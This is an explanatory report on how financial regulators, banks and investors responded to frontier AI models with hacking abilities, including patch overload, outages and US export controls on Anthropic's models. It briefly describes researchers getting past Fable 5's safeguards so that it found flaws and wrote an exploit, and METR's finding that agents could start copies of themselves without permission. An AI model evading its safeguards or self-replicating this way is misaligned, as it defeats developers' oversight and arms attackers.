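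The ECB's order covered American banks through their European units. *ECB tells banks* (Pape, 2026) lists those of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley, and describes the order as a preview of what US regulators "may eventually demand". That wording implies that American supervisors had made no comparable public demand by early July, three months after the Treasury meeting. The US Treasury was also working through the G7's cyber expert group, which it co-chairs with the Bank of England and which planned to expand its work on AI.

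Buch's letter refers banks to advice from national cybersecurity agencies, rather than bank supervisors, in Singapore, Australia and Canada. The advice includes a Singaporean advisory on the risks of frontier models. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Australia and Canada, also urged leaders on 22 June to expose fewer systems to attack and patch systems faster.

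### How too many patches can cause an outage

The authorities were afraid of software fixes as well as break-ins. In its warning, the ESRB described how having to install many patches in a short time could disrupt banks.

Until recently, people found critical flaws slowly. A researcher who found one usually gave the software's maker 90 days to fix it before telling the public. A bank could then rank the flaw against others, test the patch to make sure it did not break anything, and install it in a regular update. New models make this routine harder to follow because they find many more flaws and write exploits in minutes or hours, where a human expert needed days or weeks. A patch also helps attackers find the flaw it fixes, so they may be able to write an exploit before a bank finishes testing the patch.

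The ESRB described a choice between staying exposed and risking an outage. As an invented example, suppose a bank can test 50 urgent patches a month and normally receives 40. If the number rises to 120, the bank falls behind by 70 a month and has 210 untested patches after three months. If one untested patch in 100 would bring down an important system, installing them all would cause about two outages. Leaving them out would keep 210 known flaws open to attackers.

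An untested change can do great damage even without an attacker. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), a longer note published with the warning, cites estimates that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies alone over $5 billion.

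The number of patches has already begun to rise. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* gave the example of the security company Palo Alto Networks, whose May update covered 26 publicly listed flaws, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. AI models scanning the company's code had found most of the problems.

A bank that patches its own systems perfectly can still fail because of suppliers it shares with other banks, including power and telephone networks. A supplier may not be able to help every customer at once, or may shut down its service as a precaution, which stops the banks just as an attack would. The trouble could then spread through payments, trading and settlement, when buyers and sellers actually exchange money and assets.

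The Bank of England worked through three scenarios, in all of which banks have to patch much more. In the mildest, defenders stay ahead of attackers, and the main drawbacks are constant patching and reliance on a few AI companies. In the middle one, large banks adapt but smaller suppliers do not, so the danger comes from services that many firms share. In the worst, the models improve quickly, attackers obtain them through leaks or open-weight releases, and unpatched flaws pile up, making an attack on the whole system more likely.

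In a letter to the Treasury Committee on 9 July, Bailey (2026) wrote that a large increase in discovered flaws could become a source of systemic risk even without malicious use. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's own remedy for the danger from Mythos, adds to the patching work because every flaw a partner finds and fixes becomes another patch for someone to install. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) records the same judgement, that patching could itself cause errors and outages across connected services.

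Mosk found that large software makers kept up with the extra flaws, but he could not observe when customers installed the patches. The authorities expect problems at the installation stage, which the evidence so far does not cover.

### Three gaps the ESRB expects to widen

The ESRB argued that the new models worsen asymmetries in finance between jurisdictions, between attackers and defenders, and between rich and poor institutions.

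Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, and the ESRB named France's Mistral as the only prominent one in the EU. Anthropic and OpenAI first gave access mainly to American institutions, and later to some in the EU, though not in every member state. Anthropic then withdrew its latest models, citing US export controls. The ESRB worried that foreign banks would gain an advantage and that a foreign government could use access to pressure Europe. It called for timely access for the EU and its member states, and warned that limiting access to certain kinds of institution or certain countries would split the EU's single market in finance.

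The ESRB's objection to how Anthropic chose its partners is serious, but it does not oppose restricting access. The ESRB wanted more European defenders to have the models and did not ask for a release to everyone. It also had a political aim, since it used the occasion to call for more "strategic autonomy" in AI. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank warns banks to strengthen resilience* summarised a speech about Europe's reliance on outside providers in which Frank Elderson of the ECB's Executive Board made a similar argument.

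The ESRB thought the models make advanced hacking available to more attackers. A gang that could never have hired an expert to build exploits could get a model to do it. Banks can use the same models, but they also have to keep their services running, test every change, wait for suppliers and maintain systems that weren't designed to be secure. The ESRB expected attackers to have a "decisive" advantage in the short to medium term, but defenders to benefit more in the long run.

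The Bank of England was less sure, pointing out that the strongest models were expensive and that developers either limited access to them or tried to block harmful requests. It thought defenders might, for the time being, find frontier AI easier to use than attackers would. It expected these barriers only to delay misuse, because people get round safeguards, prices fall, and open-weight models lag the leading ones by perhaps four to eight months.

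Part of this disagreement is about timing. The ESRB was mostly describing what would happen once attackers had such models, while the Bank was mostly describing the months before that. Mosk's data show no doubling of exploited flaws up to October, which fits the Bank's account of those months. The rise in attacks that British and Japanese authorities reported in the autumn is closer to what the ESRB feared.

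The gap between rich and poor institutions comes from costs that do not shrink with the size of the bank, such as software licences, specialist staff and dealing with regulators. A weak institution can also endanger stronger ones that exchange payments with it. The Bank of England added that small firms often have simpler systems because they buy more from suppliers, but they have fewer experts and less money to install fixes quickly. Both authorities saw a case for shared defences. Partner access widens the gap at first, because Anthropic began with the largest American bank and small ones had to wait.

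The ESRB's note illustrates this with a hypothetical scenario in which criminals attack smaller banks and cryptocurrency firms. One bank fails and several cryptocurrency firms suffer catastrophic damage, but the wider system survives. The ESRB did not estimate how likely the scenario is, so it can help with planning but is not a forecast.

### What the authorities relied on

The ESRB, the Bank of England and Aldasoro and colleagues all relied heavily on AISI's tests for evidence of the models' abilities. Their documents are much better evidence than the April meetings, because AISI is a government laboratory that chose its own tasks. But they don't independently confirm one another, because they draw on the same set of tests. The authorities also cited one another. Buch's letter and the ESRB's warning refer to each other, and the ECB is a member of the ESRB. The three EU supervisory authorities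 then cited both documents in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

Much of the remaining evidence came from company figures. The Bank of England reported that by 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software. Anthropic had reported only 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the software's maintainers. In his letter that week, Bailey wrote that Anthropic "claimed to have identified" the 23,019, which was more careful wording because outsiders had not checked most of them.

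The Bank also cited Mozilla's report that it had fixed 423 Firefox bugs in one month, about 20 times its normal rate. Aldasoro and colleagues found only a sixfold rise in Firefox's security fixes. The two figures may differ because they cover different bugs or start from different months, but both show a sharp rise in patches.

The ESRB was more cautious in its note than in its formal warning. In the warning, it stated as fact that the models can "carry out fully automated cyber-attacks on complex systems". In the note, it wrote that the models "are reported to be" highly capable, used "reportedly" for several of their skills, and conceded that there was little data on their real-world use. It also explained in the note that a "fully automated" attack is one that AI agents can carry out without human help as part of a prepared system, and that the attack need not be autonomous at every step.

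The note also describes AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network but omits that the network had no active defenders. The Bank of England mentioned this and concluded that the tests do not show that a model can reliably attack a well-defended company. It supported this conclusion with separate work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that leading AI agents could plausibly start running copies of themselves without permission, but not robustly. METR was not testing cyberattacks, so its finding is only indirect evidence that the models would struggle to stay hidden in a bank's network.

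The authorities' views differ most clearly when set against the four parts of Anthropic's claim.

| Authority | Capability | Lead | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESRB | Accepted, more firmly in the warning than in the note | Expects similar models soon | Attackers ahead in the short to medium term | Wants access for EU defenders |
| Bank of England | Accepted in tests, not shown against well-defended targets | GPT-5.5 had matched the jump | Depends on progress, spread and how fast firms adapt | Buys time but will not last |
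| Buch, for the ECB | Accepted for "emerging AI models", none of them named | Not discussed | Old risks, now faster and larger | Not discussed |
| Aldasoro and colleagues | Accepted, citing AISI | GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher on expert tasks | Costs may favour attackers | Defenders should get access before attackers |

None of these central banks and supervisors disputed that the models had become much better at hacking, but they questioned how well the tests predict real attacks and how long restricting access could help. They also openly disagreed with Anthropic's early description of a model far ahead of all others. Bailey told Parliament that Mythos was "no longer the only model of its kind".

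The Bank of Spain was more tentative, at least in the spring. Its *Financial stability implications of technological disruption in cyber security* (2026) says that AI and quantum computing "could" speed up the development of hacking tools, and that this would require at least a partial rethink of security strategies.

### Taking precautions without endorsing the claim

A supervisor can have good reason to act on a developer's warning even while doubting it. As an invented example, suppose extra security work would cost a country's banks €200 million and would reduce the loss from a system-wide cyberattack from €20 billion to €15 billion. Because the work would save €5 billion in an attack, it is worth doing if the chance of one is above 4%. An official who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 60% would both send banks a letter asking for the work, so the letter alone is weak evidence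 of how much its author trusts Anthropic.

Buch's letter fits this reading well. She named neither Mythos nor Anthropic, and wrote that the change was not "tied to any single tool". She said it made existing risks faster and larger but created no entirely new ones. Much of what she asked for would also help against human hackers, and she told banks to deal with weaknesses that earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test had already exposed. A supervisor who thought Anthropic had exaggerated could have written the same letter. The postponed questionnaire is slightly stronger evidence of real concern, because the ECB gave up some routine information to make time for the work.

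In Britain, the Financial Policy Committee judged that AI had significantly increased the risks to financial stability. At the same meeting, it kept the countercyclical capital buffer, one of the main safety cushions banks must hold, at its neutral level of 2%. It also backed proposals that would slightly loosen another capital requirement for large banks. These decisions don't prove that the committee was privately relaxed about AI, because capital helps a bank absorb losses but cannot restart a payment system that has crashed.

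Officials have no model to sell, but their warnings, like a developer's, can still serve their own aims, even if those aims are sensible. Supervisors who have spent years asking banks to replace old systems can use a frightening new threat to press the point. British MPs on the Treasury Committee had been urging the finance ministry to bring large AI and cloud companies under a regime for critical suppliers, and Bailey's July letter supported putting that regime into effect.

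Some official statements did more than urge precaution. The British authorities' claim in May about skilled practitioners was a direct judgement on capability, and AISI's results gave it some support. In one test, GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish a task that took a human expert about 12 hours. Bailey wrote that "some level of restricted access is an important component of managing the risks". He thereby endorsed restriction in principle, though not Anthropic's choice of partners, and immediately added that the risks were global and needed more international cooperation.

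The banks' plans were due on 31 October. Three weeks later, in its annual review, the ECB found cyber and IT weaknesses at 92% of the banks it examined and gave nearly three-quarters of them poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). With weaknesses that common, the ECB had reason to demand better security whether or not Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said. Buch has since said that the ECB is reviewing the plans and will share its findings with the industry (Data Governance Signal, *ECB reviews significant banks' action plans on cyber threats*).

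The plans may already need additions. In July, Buch treated replacing older encryption as a slower job that needed to start at once, and promised a separate letter about the threat from quantum computers. Five weeks after the deadline, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in cryptography in use today.

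## How banks and investors responded

American banks began reporting first-quarter results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so their executives had to answer questions about it. They had good reason to sound calm, because depositors may withdraw their money if a chief executive seems frightened, however secure the bank's software is. How banks used the model and what they spent on repairs are better evidence of how seriously they took it than what their executives said.

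### What bank executives said

CIO Dive (2026) and S&P Global (2026) reported most of the statements below, many of them from earnings calls with investors.

| Date in April 2026 | Executive | View of Mythos | Access at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | David Solomon, Goldman Sachs | Much more capable, but cyber risk is an old concern | Yes |
| 14 | Jamie Dimon, JPMorganChase | AI has made cyber risk worse, but the bank is very well protected | Yes |
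| 15 | Ted Pick, Morgan Stanley | "AI is our friend" | Yes |
| 16 | Robin Vince, BNY | "Entirely predictable" | Yes |
| 17 | C. S. Venkatakrishnan, Barclays | A serious threat, with more to follow | None reported |
| 23 | Jacobo Diaz Garcia, Bankinter | A new tool for attackers and defenders alike | No |
| By 24 | Christian Sewing, Deutsche Bank | No cause for panic | No |
| 29 | Sergio Ermotti, UBS | A major issue that needs heavy investment | Some of its suppliers were testing it |

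Barclays CEO Venkatakrishnan told a meeting in Washington that there would be "a Mythos 2 and a Mythos 3", probably with "distressing frequency" (Koranyi, 2026, *Mythos a serious threat but more will follow, Barclays CEO says*). He thought older and larger banks might struggle most because of their legacy systems. Barclays was still seeking access to the model that month (O'Donoghue, *UK banks seek access to Anthropic's Mythos AI*), so he was probably relying on what Anthropic and officials had said.

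Sewing had no access either, but told journalists that Mythos was not "setting off any alarm bells", according to Starling Insights' *Banks Scramble to Access Mythos AI* (2026). The two men's disagreement is therefore weak evidence about the model. Another European bank executive without access was more careful, saying that the threat was obviously serious if Anthropic's account was true, but that it was "too early to know", according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026).

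Executives who did have Mythos mostly described it as the latest stage of a familiar problem. Solomon said bank chiefs had gone to the Treasury to discuss cyber risk before the April meeting, according to Constellation Research's *JPMorgan Chase, Goldman Sachs on Anthropic's Mythos, AI cyber risks*. His account supports Hassett's description of the meeting as fairly routine. Jeremy Barnum, JPMorganChase's chief financial officer, said the new models were part of a "continuum" that the bank had been dealing with for a long time.

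These remarks played down how surprising the advance was more than how capable Mythos was, and a predictable advance can still be large. None of the four chief executives with access said that Mythos fell short of Anthropic's description. This is weak evidence that the description was accurate, because a bank that wants to keep using a scarce tool has little reason to criticise it in public.

On 5 May, an interviewer asked Dimon and Amodei on stage whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled attacks was warranted. Neither answered directly (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question*). Dimon said cyber risk had been the bank's biggest risk for years. Amodei guessed that other AI laboratories were one to three months behind Anthropic and Chinese models perhaps six to twelve, and he thought people had roughly that long to fix the flaws.

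### What the banks found and spent

JPMorganChase was a launch partner for Mythos, and other large American banks soon began using it too. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and BNY confirmed in April that they had Mythos, and Starling Insights listed Bank of America and Citigroup among the model's reported users. BNY had also joined OpenAI's programme for verified defenders.

The banks' first results were vague. Dimon said Mythos "shows a lot of vulnerabilities that need to be fixed", but he didn't say how many there were, how serious they were or whose software contained them. The remark is still somewhat credible, because a bank gains little by telling customers that software it uses is vulnerable.

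In October, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank had brought in about 1,000 contractors during the second quarter to help fix flaws found by Mythos and other advanced models. *Bank Of America Engages Contractors To Address Software Weaknesses* (Faridi, 2026) reported that they joined about 3,000 of the bank's own technical staff. The bank put the related costs at hundreds of millions of dollars, according to International Business Times' *Bank of America Hired 1,000 Contractors to Patch Software Flaws* (2026). If each of the 4,000 people cost $150,000 a year, six months of their work would cost $300 million, which is consistent with the bank's figure.

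A month before that interview, after a week of dire warnings about AI, Moynihan and Mark Wiedman, president of the large American bank PNC, called for caution and calm, according to *BofA and PNC respond to rising AI fears* (Place, 2026). Bank of America had hired its contractors months earlier, so Moynihan's calm tone did not show how much work the bank was doing.

The spending is good evidence that AI models found many flaws worth repairing, because Bank of America doesn't sell Mythos and is unlikely to pay 1,000 contractors just to promote another company's product. But Moynihan credited several models, so the spending doesn't show how much Mythos found that the others would have missed. It is also uncertain evidence of the danger, because once a bank has a written list of its flaws, leaving them open is hard to defend to a supervisor or a court, even if attackers would never have found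 most of them.

General figures for AI budgets are less useful for judging how banks responded to Mythos, because they cover AI of every kind and were already rising before the announcement. A first-quarter survey by the accounting firm KPMG, cited by CIO Dive, put banks' projected AI spending over the next 12 months at $177 million, evidently an average per bank. That was 33% more than in the previous quarter. About 80% of the executives included cyber and data security in their AI budgets. The first quarter ended a week before the Mythos announcement, so a further rise after April would not necessarily be a response to it.

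### Repairs that may have caused outages

In May, Dimon said people used to have a week or two to install a patch, but that now "it's got to be like minutes". A bank can't properly test a change to its payment systems in minutes, and the ESRB warned in July that rushed patches could cause outages.

Several large American systems failed within a week in mid-November. Microsoft's email service went down, the aviation regulator halted flights, and customers of Chase, JPMorganChase's consumer bank, had trouble reaching their money. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency told members of Congress that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI were to blame. Her account relied on a Washington Sun report that cited three people familiar with the private talks.

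Moynihan soon gave much the same explanation in public. He said that banks had recently had glitches because they were patching systems in real time in response to AI, and that customers' money was safe (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). This explanation suits a bank because hasty repairs sound more responsible than poor maintenance and less alarming than a break-in.

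Reuters' *Patching in the AI age may underlie some of the major tech* (2026) was more cautious. It reported that the causes remained unclear, but that experts and US officials thought patching was probably a major factor. Officials also said the outages were not connected. Both statements could be true, because several companies can rush out patches in the same week without one failure causing the next.

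The number of patches had grown. Microsoft's October update fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year earlier. But attackers use only a small share of flaws. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026 and knew of attacks using 1,363 of them. Banks can't reliably predict which flaws attackers will use, so they can't limit urgent patching to those and test the other patches at an ordinary pace. They still face the choice the ESRB described.

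If the banks' explanation is right, defensive work caused some of the disruption in November. Giving defenders early access may still have been the right decision, because unpatched flaws might have led to worse failures.

### Banks without the model

S&P Global reported that no eurozone bank had access to Mythos by 8 May, according to a source with knowledge of the matter. The Dutch bank ING was working with some of the suppliers that had access and trying to shorten the time between finding a flaw and fixing it. UBS also stayed in touch with technology partners that were testing the model. The Association of German Banks said its members were already well prepared.

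Barclays, Lloyds and NatWest asked for access to Mythos in April. Three months later, the chief executive of one of Britain's largest banks said that big British lenders still had no date for getting it, according to Seers in *UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*. Harriet Rees, the chief information officer of Starling Bank and a government-appointed adviser on AI in finance, said very few banks in Britain had Mythos, mainly the British operations of American lenders.

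Anthropic said in July that it had begun offering Mythos 5 outside the United States and was working with the US government to expand access further. Rees concluded that Britain should build its own models and form relationships with AI companies in countries such as France and China. Like the ESRB, she objected to depending on American suppliers, not to restricting a dangerous model.

Smaller banks face a different problem because they often buy the software that runs their accounts and payments. Dimon said banks as a whole were "rather well protected", but that this did not mean "everything that banks rely on" was. After the Treasury meeting, the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell warned clients in a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), that software from smaller suppliers with fewer security staff might be more vulnerable.

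Giving Mythos to a small bank may therefore help less than giving it to the bank's supplier. Suppose 300 small banks rent account software from one company. A bank that has Mythos but not the source code cannot search the software thoroughly for flaws. The supplier can search it once for all 300 banks. If the supplier also runs the software on its own computers, it can install each patch for all of them at the same time, but a faulty patch would disrupt them all at once.

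Banks without access to Mythos still benefited from Project Glasswing, because partners such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation repaired software that banks everywhere use. But nobody else was going to search a bank's own programs for flaws, so being left out hurt banks with a lot of old in-house code more than banks that bought nearly all their software.

Sullivan & Cromwell advised companies to keep a full inventory of their software, require suppliers to disclose incidents promptly and separate their systems so that one break-in could not spread. The firm conceded that none of this advice was new. It also suggested relying less on suppliers that cannot demonstrate good security, which is hard for a small bank. A bank with one branch has little bargaining power over the company that runs its accounts, and moving to another can take years.

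The most direct complaint about supervision came from Dimon, the head of the largest American bank, who said the authorities could help by not overburdening banks "when we have eight regulators asking us the same damn questions every day". According to Lichtenberg, Dimon and Amodei wanted a consistent process that would focus on the most serious risks and still let companies release models every month. Fewer repeated questions might help a small bank even more, since the same person may have to answer them and install the patches.

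### Banks as customers and underwriters

Banks also buy Anthropic's ordinary products. In November the company said that the ten largest banks in the Fortune 500 used Claude, according to PYMNTS's *Barclays, Citadel and BNY Put Anthropic's Claude to Work* (2026). Barclays used it to process about 120,000 client emails a day. FIS, which supplies software to banks, and Amalgamated Bank projected that a tool built on Claude would cut the time a money-laundering investigation takes by about 98%, for example from ten hours to twelve minutes.

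A bank can buy Claude and still take Anthropic's warning seriously. Venkatakrishnan could regard Mythos as a serious threat while his staff used another model to sort emails. But as Lichtenberg noted, Anthropic saw finance as a key market and a route to customers in other industries, so it had a commercial reason to seek business from the banks it was warning.

Several banks also had a financial interest in Anthropic's success. In June the company chose Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs to lead its first public share sale, with JPMorganChase also involved, according to *Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs Land Anthropic IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026). The banks acted as underwriters, which commit to buying a company's new shares and selling them to investors. *Anthropic's IPO nets Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley $113 million apiece* (Chittum, 2026) reported the fees after the sale on 19 November.

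| Bank | Share of the sale underwritten | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $113 million |
| JPMorganChase | 10% | About $55 million (estimate) |
| Citigroup | 10% | About $55 million (estimate) |
| Bank of America | 3% | About $16.5 million (estimate) |

All five banks had confirmed or reported access to Mythos in April. The largest American banks were obvious choices both for access and for help with the sale, so the overlap does not show that Anthropic traded one for the other. Their executives' April remarks came before Anthropic publicly chose its underwriters, but it was already preparing to list its shares, and the banks may have hoped for the work.

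Underwriters have reason to speak well of a company whose shares they will sell, so these banks' praise for Anthropic may not be independent. *Anthropic IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic had kept the bankers working on its share sale from doing OpenAI business for six months. That rule protected Anthropic from a competitor but did not make the banks' opinions of its models more independent.

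The fees don't explain Bank of America's actions well. It spent hundreds of millions of dollars on repairs, at least ten times its estimated fee, and hired the contractors months before the sale. The conflict of interest is a stronger reason to discount bank executives' statements than their banks' spending.

### What share prices can show

Fortune (2026) reported that shares, particularly in software and financial companies, lost billions of dollars in value after it revealed in March that Anthropic was testing Mythos. The timing alone does not show why financial shares fell. Investors might have feared attacks on banks, expected AI to compete with financial companies, or reacted to other news.

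Aldasoro and colleagues used a more careful method to study cybersecurity companies. They estimated how much each share would normally have moved with the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies, many of them technology firms. Their model is *r* = *a* + *b* × *m* + *e*, where *r* is the share's return on a given day and *m* is the index's return. The numbers *a* and *b* describe the share's usual behaviour, and *e* is the part of the day's return that the index does not explain.

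The economists estimated *a* and *b* from prices between 2 December 2025 and 20 March 2026. They stopped before the leak so that early reactions to Mythos would not affect their measure of normal behaviour. They then calculated *e* for each day around the launch and added up the daily values.

Suppose a share has an *a* of zero and a *b* of 1.2. If the index rises by 1%, the share should rise by 1.2%, so if it falls by 4%, the unexplained change is −5.2%. If the index falls by 2% the next day, the share should fall by 2.4%, so if it falls by 5%, the unexplained change is −2.6%. The total unexplained change over the two days is −7.8%.

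The study found a sharp unexplained fall in several cybersecurity companies' shares when Anthropic announced Mythos. The economists tracked a fund of cybersecurity shares, two Glasswing partners (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks) and a group of other security companies. They set the running total to zero on 6 April, the day before the announcement, so it leaves out any earlier fall after the March leak and may understate the full reaction to Mythos.

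The result comes from only a few trading days, and the economists gave no margin of error. Comparing the shares with the Nasdaq 100 removes general market movements, but not the effects of other news about software or security companies during those days.

The fall is surprising because a more dangerous world should increase demand for protection. According to Aldasoro and colleagues, observers widely thought that investors feared existing security products would become obsolete. The economists also gave a more benign explanation, that companies might buy less protection because the new models let them defend themselves. Security companies would sell less under either explanation, so later sales figures would not clearly show which is right. Data on break-ins would be more useful, because customers should suffer fewer of them if they are replacing those products with something better.

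Prices show that some investors thought the outlook for these companies had changed, but not that those investors were right. Suppose a share is worth $100, and investors come to believe there is a one-in-five chance that Mythos will make the company worthless. The price should fall to about $80, even though investors think the company will most likely be fine. If investors believed a publicity campaign, it could cause the same fall as a real danger.

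Investors also had little independent evidence at first. Security companies' shares began to fall when Anthropic made its announcement, six days before AISI published its test results, so the fall does not independently confirm Anthropic's claims. Share prices also leave out much of the possible harm. If an attack on a shared supplier kept people from their money for a week, customers and other businesses would bear most of the losses, not a security company's shareholders.

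Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day of trading, valuing the company at $1.27 trillion, according to Chittum. Its warnings evidently did not deter investors. But investors were buying a share of the profits from all its products, so the share price is not evidence of whether they thought Mythos was dangerous, well advertised or useful.

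## Government limits on who may use the models

Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by designating the company a "supply-chain risk", which barred contractors from using its AI in military work, as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman explained for Reuters. In March 2026, federal departments were ending their own use of Anthropic's products. Weeks later, senior officials were warning banks about Mythos, and by late June the Commerce Secretary was approving a list of organisations that could use the model's successor.

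The dispute makes the government's action against Anthropic in June harder to interpret, because officials may have been quicker to act than they would have been against a competitor.

### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 after nearly two weeks of delay. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* calls the order a retreat from a brief interest in licensing the most powerful models. The final order gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, where earlier drafts had reportedly given it 90. The law firm A&O Shearman called this a compromise between the administration's national security and anti-regulation factions.

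The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified test of models' cyber skills and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government early access to it, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners that would get it next.

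Under the order, the 30 days come before release to those trusted partners, though summaries often describe them as a period before public release. If a developer gave the government 30 days and then gave partners another 30, the public would wait about two months.

The order also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Another provision was meant to help community banks, rural hospitals and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

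The order said that its section on frontier models did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The law firm King & Spalding quoted a White House post that denied the government was overseeing AI models at all and called such oversight "government overreach".

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released the two models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*, Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models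 off for everyone but kept its other models available.

Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's Project Glasswing partners. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic said the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

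Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. If so, attackers could already get elsewhere everything the bypass gave them.

Anthropic was defending its own product, but an outside expert also thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research ...", according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios later reported that part of the administration's complaint was that Anthropic had failed to respond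 seriously when Amazon raised the problem.

### The legal basis

Export controls can apply even when nothing leaves the country, because sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States can count as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company a private "is-informed" letter saying that a particular transaction needs a licence. It has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented, because it covered every foreign national in the world.

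The department cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a rule that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

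Lawyers saw a mismatch between the order and its second ground. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog pointed out that the rule covers a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under the order, a Canadian visiting an office in Ohio would have needed a licence to use Fable 5, even for routine office work.

The department also treated using a model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown noted that the department had said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

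On 18 June members of Congress wrote to the department to ask for the facts behind its decision and whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). A month later Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026).

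An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the department's authority. The controls ended after 18 days, which left a court little time to rule.

### The return of the models and the limited launch of GPT-5.6

Lutnick eased the order on 26 June. He allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list and to their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5, the version with strong cyber safeguards, remained unavailable even though Mythos 5 had those safeguards lifted. This makes sense if the government cared more about who was using a model than about its safeguards.

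The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models returned the next day, though at first only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. The company also promised to give government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards, to tell officials about serious jailbreaks, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Thomas and colleagues reported that Lutnick kept the right to require licences again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Lutnick said publicly that the two weeks of work had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), but did not explain how anyone had measured that.

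At the government's request, OpenAI had also limited its 26 June launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. According to the risk consultancy RANE (2026), OpenAI said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default" but said cooperating was the best way to reach a wider release. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

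Anthropic received an order backed by penalties, whereas OpenAI received a request. Each company ended up with a flagship model that only government-approved or government-reviewed partners could use.

### Licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to a licensing system, though he accepts that no single step created it. He made this case in August in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and returned to the subject in October in Lawfare with *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). A licensing authority decides what standard a product must meet, who may have it early and when the public may buy it. Conner argues that the administration now decides all three for the most advanced models, although Congress has not explicitly given it that power.

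Conner's argument depends on whether a developer can actually refuse. The executive order calls the framework voluntary, but ten days after Trump signed it, the government showed it could shut down a model in an evening. Conner sees that as an implicit threat to every later developer. On this view, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

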